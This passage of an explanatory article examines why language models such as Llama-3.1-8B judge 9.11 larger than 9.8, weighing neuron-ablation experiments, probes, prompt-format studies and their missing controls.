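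Monitor lets users ablate neurons by topic. The user types a phrase such as "Bible verses", and the tool zeroes the 500 neurons whose descriptions match it best, about 0.1% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers. Because the tool selects neurons only by their descriptions, it can include some that were hardly active on the question, and switching those off changes very little. It can also miss neurons that were important to the answer but have unrelated descriptions. For the Bible, 500 is well under a third of the neurons with a relevant description, so most of them stay on.

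### One question about 9.8 and 9.11

Meng and colleagues asked Llama whether 9.8 or 9.11 was bigger, and it answered 9.11. In fact 9.8 is larger by 0.69, just as 9.9 is larger than 9.11. The clusters Monitor displayed included one each about the September 11 attacks, gravity and Bible verses.

The September 11 and Bible clusters correspond to readings that produce the wrong answer. The gravity cluster fits less well, because the physical constant 9.8 is an ordinary decimal and nothing in physics puts 9.11 after it. A tool that lists whatever is active will pick up associations like this along with more useful ones.

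Meng and colleagues then switched off neurons selected by phrase, and after two ablations the model correctly answered that 9.8 was bigger. The question, its tokens and the model's weights stayed the same.

One user of Monitor fixed a different mistake in a similar way, by suppressing neurons related to an irrelevant meaning of a short string. In a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, a letter from the lab's founders, the user describes asking Llama how many times the letter r appears in "berry". Llama answered zero. Monitor displayed clusters of neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. With those neurons off, Llama gave the correct answer, two.

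However, both cases are anecdotes, and a user who tries several phrases will sometimes find one that works by luck. Meng and colleagues needed to know whether the same neurons affected comparisons they had not looked at, and whether switching off any other neurons would have worked as well.

### The test on 320 pairs

In every test pair, both numbers begin with the same whole number, from 1 to 20. One number ends in .6, .7, .8 or .9, and the other ends in .10, .11, .12 or .13. That gives 20 × 4 × 4 = 320 pairs, from 1.6 and 1.10 up to 20.9 and 20.13. Each pair appears in two prompt templates and in both orders, for a total of 1,280 queries.

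Asking in both orders controls for a preference for position, because a model that always chose the first number would score exactly 50%. The two templates matter because the wording around a question can determine whether the model answers correctly. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that the same model compared 9.8 and 9.11 incorrectly every time in one prompt format and correctly every time in another.

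The correct answer is always the number with one digit after the point, since even the smallest one-digit decimal, .6, is larger than the largest two-digit one, .13. A model that followed place value on every query would score 100%, and so would one that followed the fraction rule, which always favours the shorter number. The whole-number reading would score 0%, because even 10 is larger than 9. The zero rule would also score 0%, because none of the numbers has a zero straight after the point.

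All 320 pairs could be read as chapter and verse, because each of the first 20 chapters of Matthew has at least 13 verses. Only the 192 pairs with *X* no higher than 12 could be read as month.day dates, so if the mistakes came mainly from the date reading, they should be concentrated in those pairs.

Meng and colleagues ran the test with all neurons on, with random neurons off, and with neurons off that matched particular phrases:

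| Neurons switched off | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Chosen at random | 54% to 57% |
| Bible verses | 76% |
| Bible verses, dates and phone versions | 79% in the figure, 77% in the text |

The starting accuracy of 55% is close to chance, but the model wasn't necessarily guessing. It would score about the same if it were right almost every time in one template and wrong almost every time in the other. It could also have been following place value for some numbers and a whole-number reading for others. In any case, the error was widespread on pairs of this type and not limited to 9.11. Only 4 of the 320 pairs contain 9.11, too few to account for an error rate of 45%.

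Switching off random neurons changed accuracy by two points at most. Switching off the Bible-verse neurons raised it by 21 points, which is roughly 270 more correct answers, and removed nearly half of the errors. The random control therefore rules out the explanation that almost any interference would have improved the model's answers. The effect depends on which neurons are off, and the neuron descriptions, though imprecise, contain enough information to find ones that matter.

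The result is still odd, since the question has nothing to do with the Bible. The neurons may track a general pattern, a small number followed by a separator and another small number, and Bible verses may only be the most common example of it in the text behind the neurons' descriptions. Alternatively, the model may treat 9.11 partly as a verse.

*Monitor* reports 79% accuracy in its chart but 77% in its text for switching off all three groups of neurons together. The gap is about 26 answers out of 1,280 and doesn't affect the main result, since both figures are more than 20 points above the starting accuracy. It matters more for judging the effect of adding the date and phone-version neurons to the Bible-verse ablation, which is a gain of three points using the chart's figure and one point using the text's. Random ablations shifted accuracy by one or two points, so the combined result is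 weak evidence that switching off the extra neurons helped at all.

Version neurons also had a smaller effect than Bible-verse neurons. This counts against the version-number conjecture but doesn't refute it. A search for "phone versions" would find neurons with descriptions about phones, but a model could order version numbers using neurons with other descriptions, including ones about the Bible.

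Meng and colleagues left the September 11 neurons out of this test, although they formed one of the clusters for the original question. Those neurons were active only on 9.11, which occurs in 16 of the 1,280 queries. Even if switching them off had corrected all 16 answers, accuracy would have risen by just 1.25 percentage points.

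## What switching neurons off shows about the cause

It is tempting to sum up the neuron experiment by saying that Llama got the comparison wrong because it mistook the numbers for Bible verses. This summary runs together four claims:

- The Bible-verse neurons are active when the model answers wrongly.
- Their activity contributes to the wrong answers.
- Switching them off makes wrong answers less common.
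- The model answers wrongly because it reads the numbers as chapter and verse.

Switching the neurons off reduced errors in this model on these 1,280 queries, which is good evidence that the neurons, as a group, contribute to the errors. It doesn't establish that the model reads the numbers as verses, which Meng and colleagues offered as speculation. The improvement could have several other explanations, and the choice of test pairs makes one of them hard to rule out.

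### From activity to cause

A neuron can be active during an error without affecting it. Sandoval ran into this problem when he searched the same model for neurons that might cause the error about 9.8 and 9.11. He picked the eight neurons in layers 7 to 15 that were most active in a prompt format where Llama failed, relative to one where it succeeded. He then pushed their activations towards their values in the successful format, using a range of strengths, but no answers improved.

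Identifying suspiciously active neurons did not lead to a correction. Sandoval concluded that the model needs the same neurons for right and wrong answers. A simpler explanation is that most of the eight neurons had nearly identical activations in the two formats, so shifting their activations from one format's values towards the other's changed very little.

Ablation is better evidence than activity because it changes the neurons and measures the result. But setting a neuron to zero can remove more than its response to the question. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.5 on ordinary text and 0.6 on 9.11. Setting it to zero removes the full 0.6, although only 0.1 of that is a response to 9.11. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem in their verb experiment by setting neurons to their average activation. Doing the same with the Bible-verse neurons would help show whether the improvement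 comes from removing their response to the question or their usual activity.

The result also comes from switching off 500 neurons together. Switching off a few dozen of them could account for the whole gain, while switching off the rest could have no effect or even make the answers slightly worse.

The verse explanation also requires that the neurons mark the numbers as a Bible reference even though the text is a maths question, and that later layers use this information to order the numbers. One check would be to ask Llama whether Matthew 9:11 comes after Matthew 9:9, with the neurons on and then off. If switching them off made the model worse at ordering verses, the verse explanation would be much stronger. If the model ordered verses just as well, the neurons would probably be affecting the decimal question in some other way.

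### Other explanations for the improvement

The model may do worse when too many irrelevant concepts are active at once. If so, the Bible is only a distraction, and it doesn't matter that verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:9.

Some support for this comes from a user who corrected Llama's count of the letter r in "berry" by suppressing currency and Indian-city neurons. Facts about rupees don't imply that "berry" contains no r, so those neurons seem to have interfered with the answer without supplying a wrong rule. In a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, the user says the fix has "a similar shape" to the one for 9.8 and 9.11.

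This is still an anecdote about one word. The user had been trying to fix letter-counting errors with SAEs for a while before this attempt with Monitor worked, and the comment mentions no control. Switching off the neurons may have only made Llama less likely to answer zero, which would make it wrong about words that have no r.

Two things count against distraction explaining the decimal error. If the number of active concepts were the problem, switching off the date and phone-version neurons as well should have helped noticeably, but it added only one to three points. Distraction also doesn't explain why models favoured 9.11 in particular, since it should cause mistakes in both directions.

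The random control doesn't rule out distraction. Most neurons are probably close to inactive on any one question, so switching off a random 500 removes little activity. Switching off 500 neurons tied to a topic the question activates may remove much more. A stricter control would use neurons that are equally active on the question but have unrelated descriptions. The gravity neurons are an obvious choice, because gravity gives no reason to put 9.11 above 9.8. If switching them off also raised accuracy by about 20 points, the link with verses would hardly matter.

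Neurons are typically polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several concepts, so the "Bible" neurons may also have other functions, including comparing numbers. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Fereidouni and colleagues, who found that SAE features come closer than neurons to having one meaning each.

Earlier work also found neurons that compare numbers. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes a 2023 experiment by Hanna, Liu and Variengien on GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model. They gave it sentence openings such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" and had it predict the next two digits, which should be more than 32. Specific neurons in the feed-forward layers took part in this comparison.

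Choosing a number above 32 after a fixed "17" is much like choosing 11 over 9 after a fixed "9.". If some of Llama's Bible-verse neurons do this kind of comparison, switching them off would weaken the model's tendency to put 11 above 9. Accuracy on the decimal test would then rise even if Bible verses played no part in the error, and the model would probably get worse at comparing whole numbers.

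Sandoval's results are compatible with this. In five of the six layers he examined, between 40% and 80% of the SAE features active in the failing format were also active in the successful one, so the model uses many of the same parts whether it gets the comparison right or wrong. But he labelled the features from their activity alone and did not test what each one does.

The neuron descriptions may also be inaccurate. The random control shows that they have some value, but they may capture only part of what a neuron does, because Choi and colleagues based them mainly on extracts with extreme activations. "Bible verses" could therefore describe a neuron's strongest activations well but be a misleading guide to its role in a question about decimals.

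It would also be a problem if the researchers had chosen and tested the groups of neurons on the same examples. The direct overlap is small. The question that first suggested the Bible, about 9.8 and 9.11, accounts for only 4 of the 1,280 queries, and correcting all four would raise accuracy by 0.3 percentage points.

The choice of phrases matters more. Trying twenty phrases on the full test and reporting the best three would exaggerate the effect, because some phrases would do well by luck. Luck is unlikely to produce a gain of 21 points when switching off random sets of neurons moved accuracy by only one or two, but the effects of sets chosen by topic may vary more. Choosing the phrases on half of the pairs and testing them on the other half would show whether the gain holds up on pairs that weren't used to choose them.

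### A test set where the shorter number is always larger

In all 320 pairs, the number with one digit after the point is larger. Any change that makes the model choose the shorter number more often will therefore raise its accuracy, even if the model gets no better at comparing decimals.

To see how this could happen, let *s* be the score of the token that completes the shorter number minus the score of the token that completes the longer one. The model favours the shorter number when *s* is above zero. Now suppose that switching off some neurons adds 1 to *s* on every question, whatever the numbers are:

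| Pair | Correct answer | *s* before | *s* after | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 and 9.11 | 9.9 (shorter) | −0.5 | 0.5 | wrong to right |
| 9.2 and 9.31 | 9.31 (longer) | −0.5 | 0.5 | right to wrong |

The same change corrects the first answer and makes the second wrong, but the experiment only included pairs like the first. If Llama's accuracy on pairs like 9.2 and 9.31 had fallen from 90% to 69% while its accuracy on the original pairs rose from 55% to 76%, its average over the two kinds of pair would have stayed at 72.5%. The figures for pairs like 9.2 and 9.31 are invented, but the published results don't rule out a trade-off like this.

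Bible-verse neurons could plausibly have such an effect. In a chapter with 30 verses, 21 verse numbers have two digits, so a neuron that is active on Bible references might raise the scores of two-digit tokens after any separator, regardless of which number is larger. Switching it off would then make "10", "11", "12" and "13" less likely, and in this test those tokens always complete the wrong answer.

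The missing control is a set of pairs where the longer number is larger, such as 9.2 and 9.31. One way to build it is to subtract the decimal part of each number in the original test from 1, so that 9.9 and 9.11 become 9.1 and 9.89. This gives 320 new pairs with the same gaps as the old ones, but with the longer number always larger.

Endings like .89 are too high for most verses and for any date, so these pairs would not test the verse reading well. Matthew has a verse 9:31, but 9.2 and 9.31 differ by only 0.11, and models do worse on close pairs. The best test would probably include both kinds of pair and measure how much accuracy on each changes when the neurons are switched off.

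Such pairs would also help separate the explanations, especially alongside two other tests. One is to compare whole numbers of equal length, such as 11 and 15, with the Bible-verse neurons off. The other is to repeat the original test with the gravity neurons off. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | 9.2 and 9.31, Bible neurons off | 11 and 15, Bible neurons off | Original pairs, gravity neurons off |
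|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads the numbers as verses | little change | little change | little change |
| Active concepts distract the model | same or better | same or better | better |
| The neurons compare whole numbers | worse | worse | little change |
| The neurons favour longer numbers | worse | little change | little change |

The verse explanation predicts little change on 9.2 and 9.31 because verse order and place value both favour 9.31.

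No one seems to have published a test of Transluce's neurons on pairs in which the longer number is larger. Sandoval corrected the same model's error by changing attention heads, but in all five pairs he tested, the shorter number is larger. His results therefore can't rule out a general preference for shorter numbers either.

The closest experiment to the missing control used a different model. In the blog post *Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs*, Divyansh Singhvi asked Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small chat model from Google, questions of the form "Is 9.11 > 9.9?" and allowed only Yes or No as answers. Each category had 500 questions, and Yes was correct for about half of them. The two decimals in each pair had the same whole-number part.

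| Numbers compared | Accuracy when Yes is correct | Accuracy when No is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Decimals of different lengths | 100% | 15% |
| Decimals of the same length | 100% | 5% |
| Whole numbers of different lengths | 99% | 71% |
| Whole numbers of the same length | 99% | 74% |

Gemma answered Yes to almost every question about decimals. It would have got nearly all of them right if Singhvi had asked only questions where Yes was correct, and nearly all of them wrong if the correct answer was always No. Its overall accuracy on decimals of different lengths was about 58%, close to Llama's 55%, so a score just above chance can hide a strong preference for one answer.

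When two decimals have the same length, comparing their digits as whole numbers gives the correct order. Yet the model was wrong on 95% of these pairs when the correct answer was No. A preference for answering Yes can explain those errors, but reading the digits as whole numbers can't.

Singhvi also tried an ablation, switching off the 50 neurons, out of 9,216 in the final feed-forward layer, that most pushed the model towards wrong answers. Accuracy improved, with some of the largest gains on decimals of different lengths. The questions included both Yes and No answers, so a general shift towards No could not have raised accuracy on all of them. To avoid choosing and testing on the same examples, he repeated the test by choosing the neurons on one part of the data and measuring accuracy on the rest. The results were similar.

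The experiment, which took about 15 hours, doesn't replace the missing control. It balances Yes and No answers, but the write-up doesn't give separate results for pairs where the longer decimal is larger and pairs where the shorter one is. Singhvi noted that the model still seemed sensitive to length after the neurons were switched off when the correct answer was No.

### Locating an error and correcting it

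Research on another kind of mathematical error shows why testing both kinds of answer matters. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) examines solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B calculated a determinant, a single number computed from a grid of numbers. It got all the products right but wrote a minus where it needed a plus, so it answered 323 instead of 83.

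Agarwal and colleagues tested whether finding where a model sets a sign is enough to correct that sign. They studied five open models on two tasks, determinants and integration by parts (a calculus method that introduces minus signs). They collected 3,253 solutions with right and wrong signs, used 1,000 to choose which layers to change and how, and kept the other 2,253 for testing. They fixed the criteria for success in advance, and 23 of the 29 predictions they scored met them.

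To find which layers determined the sign, the researchers replayed each solution up to the sign and measured at each layer how far the sign the model had written was ahead of the other one. This lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers for 70% to 100% of the errors, depending on the model and task. They then tried to change the sign by subtracting a pattern associated with minus signs from the model's internal numbers at the layers they had identified.

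This worked much better in some cases than in others. On the test solutions, the strongest version of the change flipped 13 of 14 minus signs (93%) when Llama-3.3-70B was integrating by parts, but only about 4% for Phi-4 on either task. Phi-4's decisions were the easiest to locate, with 97% of its determinant errors and all of its integration errors peaking in the last quarter.

Part of the reason is that Phi-4 scored the signs it wrote much higher than the alternatives. On determinants, the typical lead was 17.8 points, which makes the written sign about 50 million times as probable as the other. That lead also came from about 15 layers, so changing a few had little effect.

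Even where the change worked, it was not really correcting errors. The table gives the results for determinants at the strongest setting, with both batches of solutions combined:

| Model | Minus signs flipped in wrong solutions | Correct minus signs broken | Correct plus signs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 95% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 39% | 59% | 10% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 28% | 42% | 0% |
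| Mistral-Small-24B | 34% | 63% | 79% |
| Phi-4-14B | 3% | 1% | 4% |

In Llama, the change broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs and none of the 72 correct plus signs. It made the model write fewer minus signs, whether they were right or wrong. If Agarwal and colleagues had tested only wrong minus signs, they could easily have mistaken this for a repair. Transluce's test has the same weakness, since every correct answer in it is the shorter number. Switching off the Bible-verse neurons could have made Llama choose longer numbers less often in general.

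The study also had a stronger control than Transluce's. Subtracting a random pattern of the same size as the minus pattern flipped only 1 of 923 signs, so the size of the change can't explain the results. In its random control, Transluce switched off the same number of neurons but may have removed much less total activity.

An ablation that has little effect doesn't prove that the removed component plays no part in the error. Removing the minus pattern from one layer at a time usually had almost no effect, but removing it from five layers together sharply reduced the wrong sign's lead in Llama on both tasks and in Qwen on determinants. Several layers had the same effect, so the others could make up for the loss of one. The same may be true of the phone-version neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Switching them off along with the Bible-verse neurons had little additional effect, but neurons that stayed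 on may have made up for their loss.

The comparison is limited because Agarwal and colleagues studied larger models and changed patterns across whole layers, whereas Transluce switched off neurons with matching descriptions. Agarwal and colleagues' results show that a change to a model can correct many errors and beat a careful random control, yet still fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They don't show that the Bible-verse neurons merely favour longer numbers.

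### How the claim changed in retelling

Four months after Transluce published its demonstration, the Bible explanation appeared in *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, a popular video introduction to language models by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy (2025). Karpathy used the 9.11 question as an example of a failure that puzzles even people who understand how the models work. When he tried it, ChatGPT answered that 9.11 was bigger and then explained why it was smaller. On another try, it ended with the wrong answer.

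Karpathy said that neurons usually associated with Bible verses "light up" inside the network, and that the model finds it "cognitively very distracting" that 9.11 comes after 9.9 in the Bible. He was repeating what a team had told him about its in-depth study, and said he had not read the paper it published. He didn't name the team, but his account closely matches Transluce's work.

This version mentions that the neurons were active but leaves out the best evidence, which is that switching them off improved the answers while switching off random neurons did not. It also leaves out dates, phone versions and the September 11 attacks, so the Bible is the only explanation it gives. Finally, it applies a result from Llama-3.1-8B to ChatGPT, whose neurons Transluce did not examine in this experiment.

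Karpathy's wording also combines two explanations. If the model is distracted, other irrelevant concepts should cause errors too, whereas if it follows the order of Bible verses, only concepts that put 9.11 after 9.9 should. But he told viewers that the phenomenon "doesn't fully make sense" and that nobody fully understood it.

The explanation changed again in a published transcript of the video. The transcriber, André Cabannes, added a footnote to the passage about Bible verses, describing 9.9 and 9.11 as a way of numbering sections and subsections. Transluce did not test any neurons chosen for section numbers.

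## Digit codes, prompt format and late layers as other causes

To compare two numbers, a model has to represent them, work out which is larger and turn the result into an answer. The error about 9.11 could start at any of these steps, and the Bible-verse neurons might only add to it. Researchers have found weaknesses in how models represent digits, in what the last layers do to a comparison, and in how Llama responds to the text around a question. Much of this work uses whole numbers or mixed notation, so it is often only indirect evidence about 9.11.

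### How models represent digits

When a language model gets a sum wrong, its answer often differs from the right one in a single digit. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, give the example 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833. A model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834, even though the last two are closer. They tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, and most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100.

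They also asked the model to compare whole numbers below 1,000 that differ in only one digit, such as 121 and 171:

| Digit that differs | Correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 4,054 | 356 | 8% |
| Tens | 4,351 | 140 | 3% |
| Units | 4,232 | 259 | 6% |

Llama did worst on pairs whose hundreds differ. A model that judged the numbers by their overall size should do best on those pairs, because the numbers are at least 100 apart.

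Levy and Geva suspected that the model represents each digit separately, and tested this with **probes**, simple formulas that researchers train to read information from a model's internal activity. The input to a probe is a **hidden state**, the list of numbers that the model holds for one token at one layer. Their probes place the ten digits around a circle, like hours on a clock, with digit *t* at the point

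(cos(2π*t*/10), sin(2π*t*/10))

Each probe computes two weighted sums of the hidden state. These are the coordinates of a point, and the point's angle gives the digit. Each digit position (units, tens and so on) has its own probe.

The researchers trained the probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on another 200. From layer 3 upwards, the probes recovered every digit for an average of 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for other number bases were usually right for no more than 20% of numbers. Probes that gave each of the 2,000 numbers its own position on a single circle were right less than 1% of the time.

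The two models gave nearly the same result, although Llama has one token for each number up to 999 and Mistral has one token per digit. So the digit code is not just a by-product of how the tokenizer splits numbers.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Levy and Geva also changed the digits inside Llama. Reversing both coordinates moves a digit to the opposite side of the circle, which adds or subtracts 5 and should turn 375 into 325. They made this change at layer 3 on prompts such as "375 + 0 =". Llama produced exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and about half of its outputs were close to it. A similar edit based on the number's overall size produced the intended number less than 1% of the time.

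This is good evidence that Llama uses the digit code, but most edits missed their target. The researchers had made them as strong as they could while still getting numbers as output. The researchers acknowledge that the model may also represent numbers in other ways.

Other studies suggest that language models do encode the values of numbers. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* recovered values with linear probes, which look for a direction in the hidden state along which the numbers get steadily larger. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* decoded values almost perfectly from the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes a helix, which combines a circular code with a linear one.

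Models therefore probably represent both the digits and the overall size of a number, so "by digit, not by value" is too strong a summary. These results also make it hard to accept Ni's version of the tokenization explanation, in which the model compares the final tokens without representing their magnitude.

### What a digit code implies for 9.11

A digit code doesn't lead to the wrong answer by itself, because comparing 9.9 and 9.11 digit by digit from the left gives the right order.

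The error requires the model to assign the digits to the wrong places. As a whole number, 11 has a 1 in the tens place and 9 has nothing there. If the model keeps these places for tokens after a decimal point, the tens digit decides the comparison and 11 is judged larger, which is the same whole-number reading carried out digit by digit.

Levy and Geva studied only whole numbers. They expected the digit code to extend to fractions but left this for future work. Researchers could test this by training a probe to read the tens digit of a standalone "11" and applying it to the "11" in 9.11. If the probe still worked, the model would be representing the digits after the point as it represents a whole number.

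Misreading of digits is a less likely cause. Llama 3 8B made errors on 3% to 8% of the one-digit comparisons, whereas its successor Llama-3.1-8B was wrong on 45% of Transluce's decimal questions. Misreading also wouldn't consistently favour 9.11, because a misread 9 before the point could affect either number. After the point, misreading a digit by one step could turn 9.9 into 9.0, since 9 is next to 0 on the circle, and make it the smaller number. But a one-step error there can't bring 9.8 below 9.11, and Llama gets that pair wrong too.

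### What probes recover and what models answer

A model could also work out the right order and then fail to use it in the answer. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, looked for this in questions that mix two notations, such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" They compared each model's answers with those of a probe trained on the hidden state at the end of the question. They then trained the models themselves on the same 8,000 examples that the probes had learned from:

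| Model | Answers | Probe | Answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% |

The probes did far better than the models' original answers, but the comparison isn't quite fair because each probe learned from 8,000 examples, while the model had only one in its prompt. After training on the same 8,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did slightly better than its own probe.

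Some models may hardly have compared the numbers. Llama-2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number. When the researchers swapped the two numbers in the prompt's example, Llama-2 always chose the first instead. Its score near 50% therefore reflects copying a pattern from the example, and doesn't show that it compared the numbers correctly and then lost the result.

Yuchi and colleagues also trained probes to estimate the size of each number. The typical error for Mistral was 2.3% on simple prompts but 19% on numbers in scientific papers. When two numbers were within about 15% of each other, comparing the two estimates was no better than guessing. Since 9.9 is only about 9% larger than 9.11, a size estimate this rough would probably not be enough to order them, and the model would have to use the digits.

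The mixed-notation error is also different from the one about 9.11. Yuchi and colleagues mention in a footnote that models compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. Their dataset probably explains why this seems to conflict with Transluce's results for Llama-3.1-8B. Its numbers had two to nine digits before any decimal point, so two of them would rarely share a whole-number part, and the whole-number reading can be wrong only when they do.

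Probes on the later layers worked well for every model, so their accuracy does little to distinguish the models that answered well from those that didn't. Probes on the first three layers were weaker, but they did better on the models that gave better answers. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that models may answer wrongly because the information in the later layers arrives too late to use. They didn't change this information while a model was answering, so the suggestion remains untested. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a counting task and attributes it to how the model routes information internally.

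A more direct test for 9.11 would be to train a probe on pairs where the whole-number reading is right, such as 9.31 and 9.20, and then apply it to pairs where that reading is wrong, such as 9.9 and 9.11. If the probe chose 9.9 while the model answered 9.11, the model would probably be making the correct comparison internally but not using it in its answer. If the probe also chose 9.11, the internal comparison would be wrong. Training on pairs where the whole-number reading fails would spoil the test, because the probe could learn place value from the digit codes even if the model had not.

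### A shift towards "Yes" in Gemma's last layers

Singhvi argues in the blog post *Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs* that the final layer causes Gemma-2-2B-IT's tendency to answer Yes to almost all questions about decimals. To see when this preference appeared, Singhvi used the **logit lens**, which applies the model's final scoring step to the hidden state at each earlier layer. This gives roughly the answer the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. Accuracy was near chance for most of the model and peaked at layer 23. Singhvi puts it at 80% to 90% just before the end. By layer 25, the last one, accuracy had fallen, and for decimals it was almost at chance.

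He then replaced the output of the last layer's feed-forward part with the corresponding output from the previous layer, and accuracy improved. Replacing other parts of the last layer had no effect or made the answers worse. The improvement agrees with his ablation, in which switching off 50 neurons in the same feed-forward part also helped.

Singhvi concludes that the last layer corrupts a correct comparison. But the peak at layer 23 is also where the model's preference for Yes disappears, and that preference returns in the last two layers. Suppose the score for Yes minus the score for No is 0.5 when Yes is correct and −0.5 when No is correct. If a later layer adds 1 to both, they become 1.5 and 0.5, and the model always answers Yes. The two kinds of question are still 1 apart, so the comparison hasn't been lost. In Singhvi's plots of the last layer, the two kinds of question remain separate,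 which fits a returning preference for Yes better than a corrupted comparison.

A preference for Yes also can't explain the original error, because it produces the wrong answer to "Is 9.11 > 9.9?" but the right answer to "Is 9.9 > 9.11?", and it doesn't apply to "Which is bigger?". The post's figures for individual layers are best treated as preliminary.

### The effect of prompt format on Llama

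Sandoval tested the same model as Transluce, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on a nearly identical question, "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" He used three formats. The plain format had "Answer:" after the question, the Q&A format had "Q:" before it and "A:" after it, and the chat format used the special markers from Llama's chat training. In his main results, Llama was always right in the plain format, always wrong in the Q&A format and wrong 95% of the time in the chat format.

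Using the logit lens, Sandoval found that the formats diverged clearly at layer 25 of 32. In the plain format the most probable next token was "9", while in the Q&A format "both" had a probability of 36.5% and "9" only 0.3%. He treats "9" as the start of the correct answer, 9.8, but it is also the start of 9.11. The result therefore shows how early the model settles on beginning with a number, but not which number it will choose.

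He then tried **activation patching**, which copies activity from one run of a model into another. Copying a whole layer from a plain run into a Q&A run produced gibberish, but when he copied only layer 10's attention output, Llama gave the right answer. The same change at layer 9 or 11 didn't work. Copying from the Q&A run into the plain run made the model give the wrong answer.

Layer 10 has 32 attention heads. According to Sandoval, copying any eight of the sixteen even-numbered heads fixed the error. Copying seven was never enough, and copying odd-numbered heads never helped. He concludes that even-numbered heads compare numbers and odd-numbered heads do other work.

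The patching doesn't support a claim this strong. The copied activity comes from a run that ends in the right answer, so a successful repair suggests only that some of the difference between the formats passes through layer 10. It doesn't show that the heads compare numbers. Sandoval also matched the two runs by position, although the opening "Q:" shifts the rest of the question to later positions, so some of the copied activity went to a different token from the one it came from.

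The split between even and odd heads also has no obvious reason. Head numbers are only labels, and nothing in the layer's design gives even-numbered heads a different role. Training could produce such a split by chance, but only strong evidence would make this believable.

### Contradictions in the format study

Sandoval ran the main tests 1,000 times, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. He ran them at **temperature** 0. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is, and at 0 the model always takes the most probable one. The same prompt then produces the same reply every time, so 1,000 repeats amount to one observation. He reports a 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% for the repair, but this interval doesn't measure whether the repair would work on other questions.

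With these settings, the error rate for one question in one format should be either 0% or 100%. Yet Sandoval reports the chat format's error rate as 95% in one place and 100% in another. To compare other models, he ran each one ten times at temperature 0, so each error rate should be a multiple of 10%. Five of the twelve he reports are not, including 95% for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

Other parts of the paper contradict each other:

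- The main text lists "Q: ... A:" as a prompt that always fails, but an appendix lists it as the one that reliably works.
- The introduction states that the repair needs all 32 heads and that no smaller set has even a partial effect. The later results state that any eight even-numbered heads are enough.
- One table gives single heads a success rate of 0%, while a figure gives each even-numbered head used alone a success rate of 100%.

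The description of the head tests is also hard to believe. Sandoval writes that he tested every combination of one to sixteen heads, separately for the even and odd groups, with 50 runs each. That makes 131,070 combinations and about 6.6 million runs. He reports a total computing time of four to five hours, which would require more than 360 runs a second, one at a time. Elsewhere he describes the evidence as just over 3,000 trials.

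The claim that the repair works on 80% of pairs is wrong as well. Sandoval tested five pairs:

| Pair | Difference | Plain format | Q&A format | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 0.69 | correct | wrong | worked |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | 0.58 | correct | correct | not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | 0.05 | correct | correct | not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | 0.15 | correct | correct | not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | 0.79 | unclear | wrong | failed |

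The repair worked on one of the five pairs, though only two of them had an error to repair. Sandoval suggests that it failed on 10.9 and 10.11 because of tokenization. A simpler explanation is that the plain format gave no clear answer for this pair, so there was no correct run to copy from.

A model that always used the whole-number reading in the Q&A format would have got all five pairs wrong, but Llama got only two wrong. The Bible and date readings also put 8.12 after 8.7, yet Llama chose 8.7. The closeness of the numbers doesn't explain the errors either, because the two pairs Llama got wrong have the largest differences. Both of those pairs contain .11, which could mean that this ending is especially hard for the model, but five questions are too few to tell.

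The only listed version of Sandoval's paper is dated August 26, 2025, and no independent replication seems to have appeared. *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, a news item from his university, NYU Tandon, wrongly reports a 60% improvement in accuracy. In the paper, 60% is the share of the attention pattern that had to be replaced for the repair to work.

Prompt format still plausibly affects the answer, as line breaks did in the forum tests on GPT-5. Anyone with a copy of Llama could check Sandoval's three prompts in a few minutes. The claims about eight attention heads and their even numbering need much better evidence.

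### Comparison heads in other models

The nearest independent evidence about these heads comes from a student workshop paper, *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, by Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026). They looked for the parts of six models that compare whole numbers, using questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" Each model answered at least 98% of the questions correctly.

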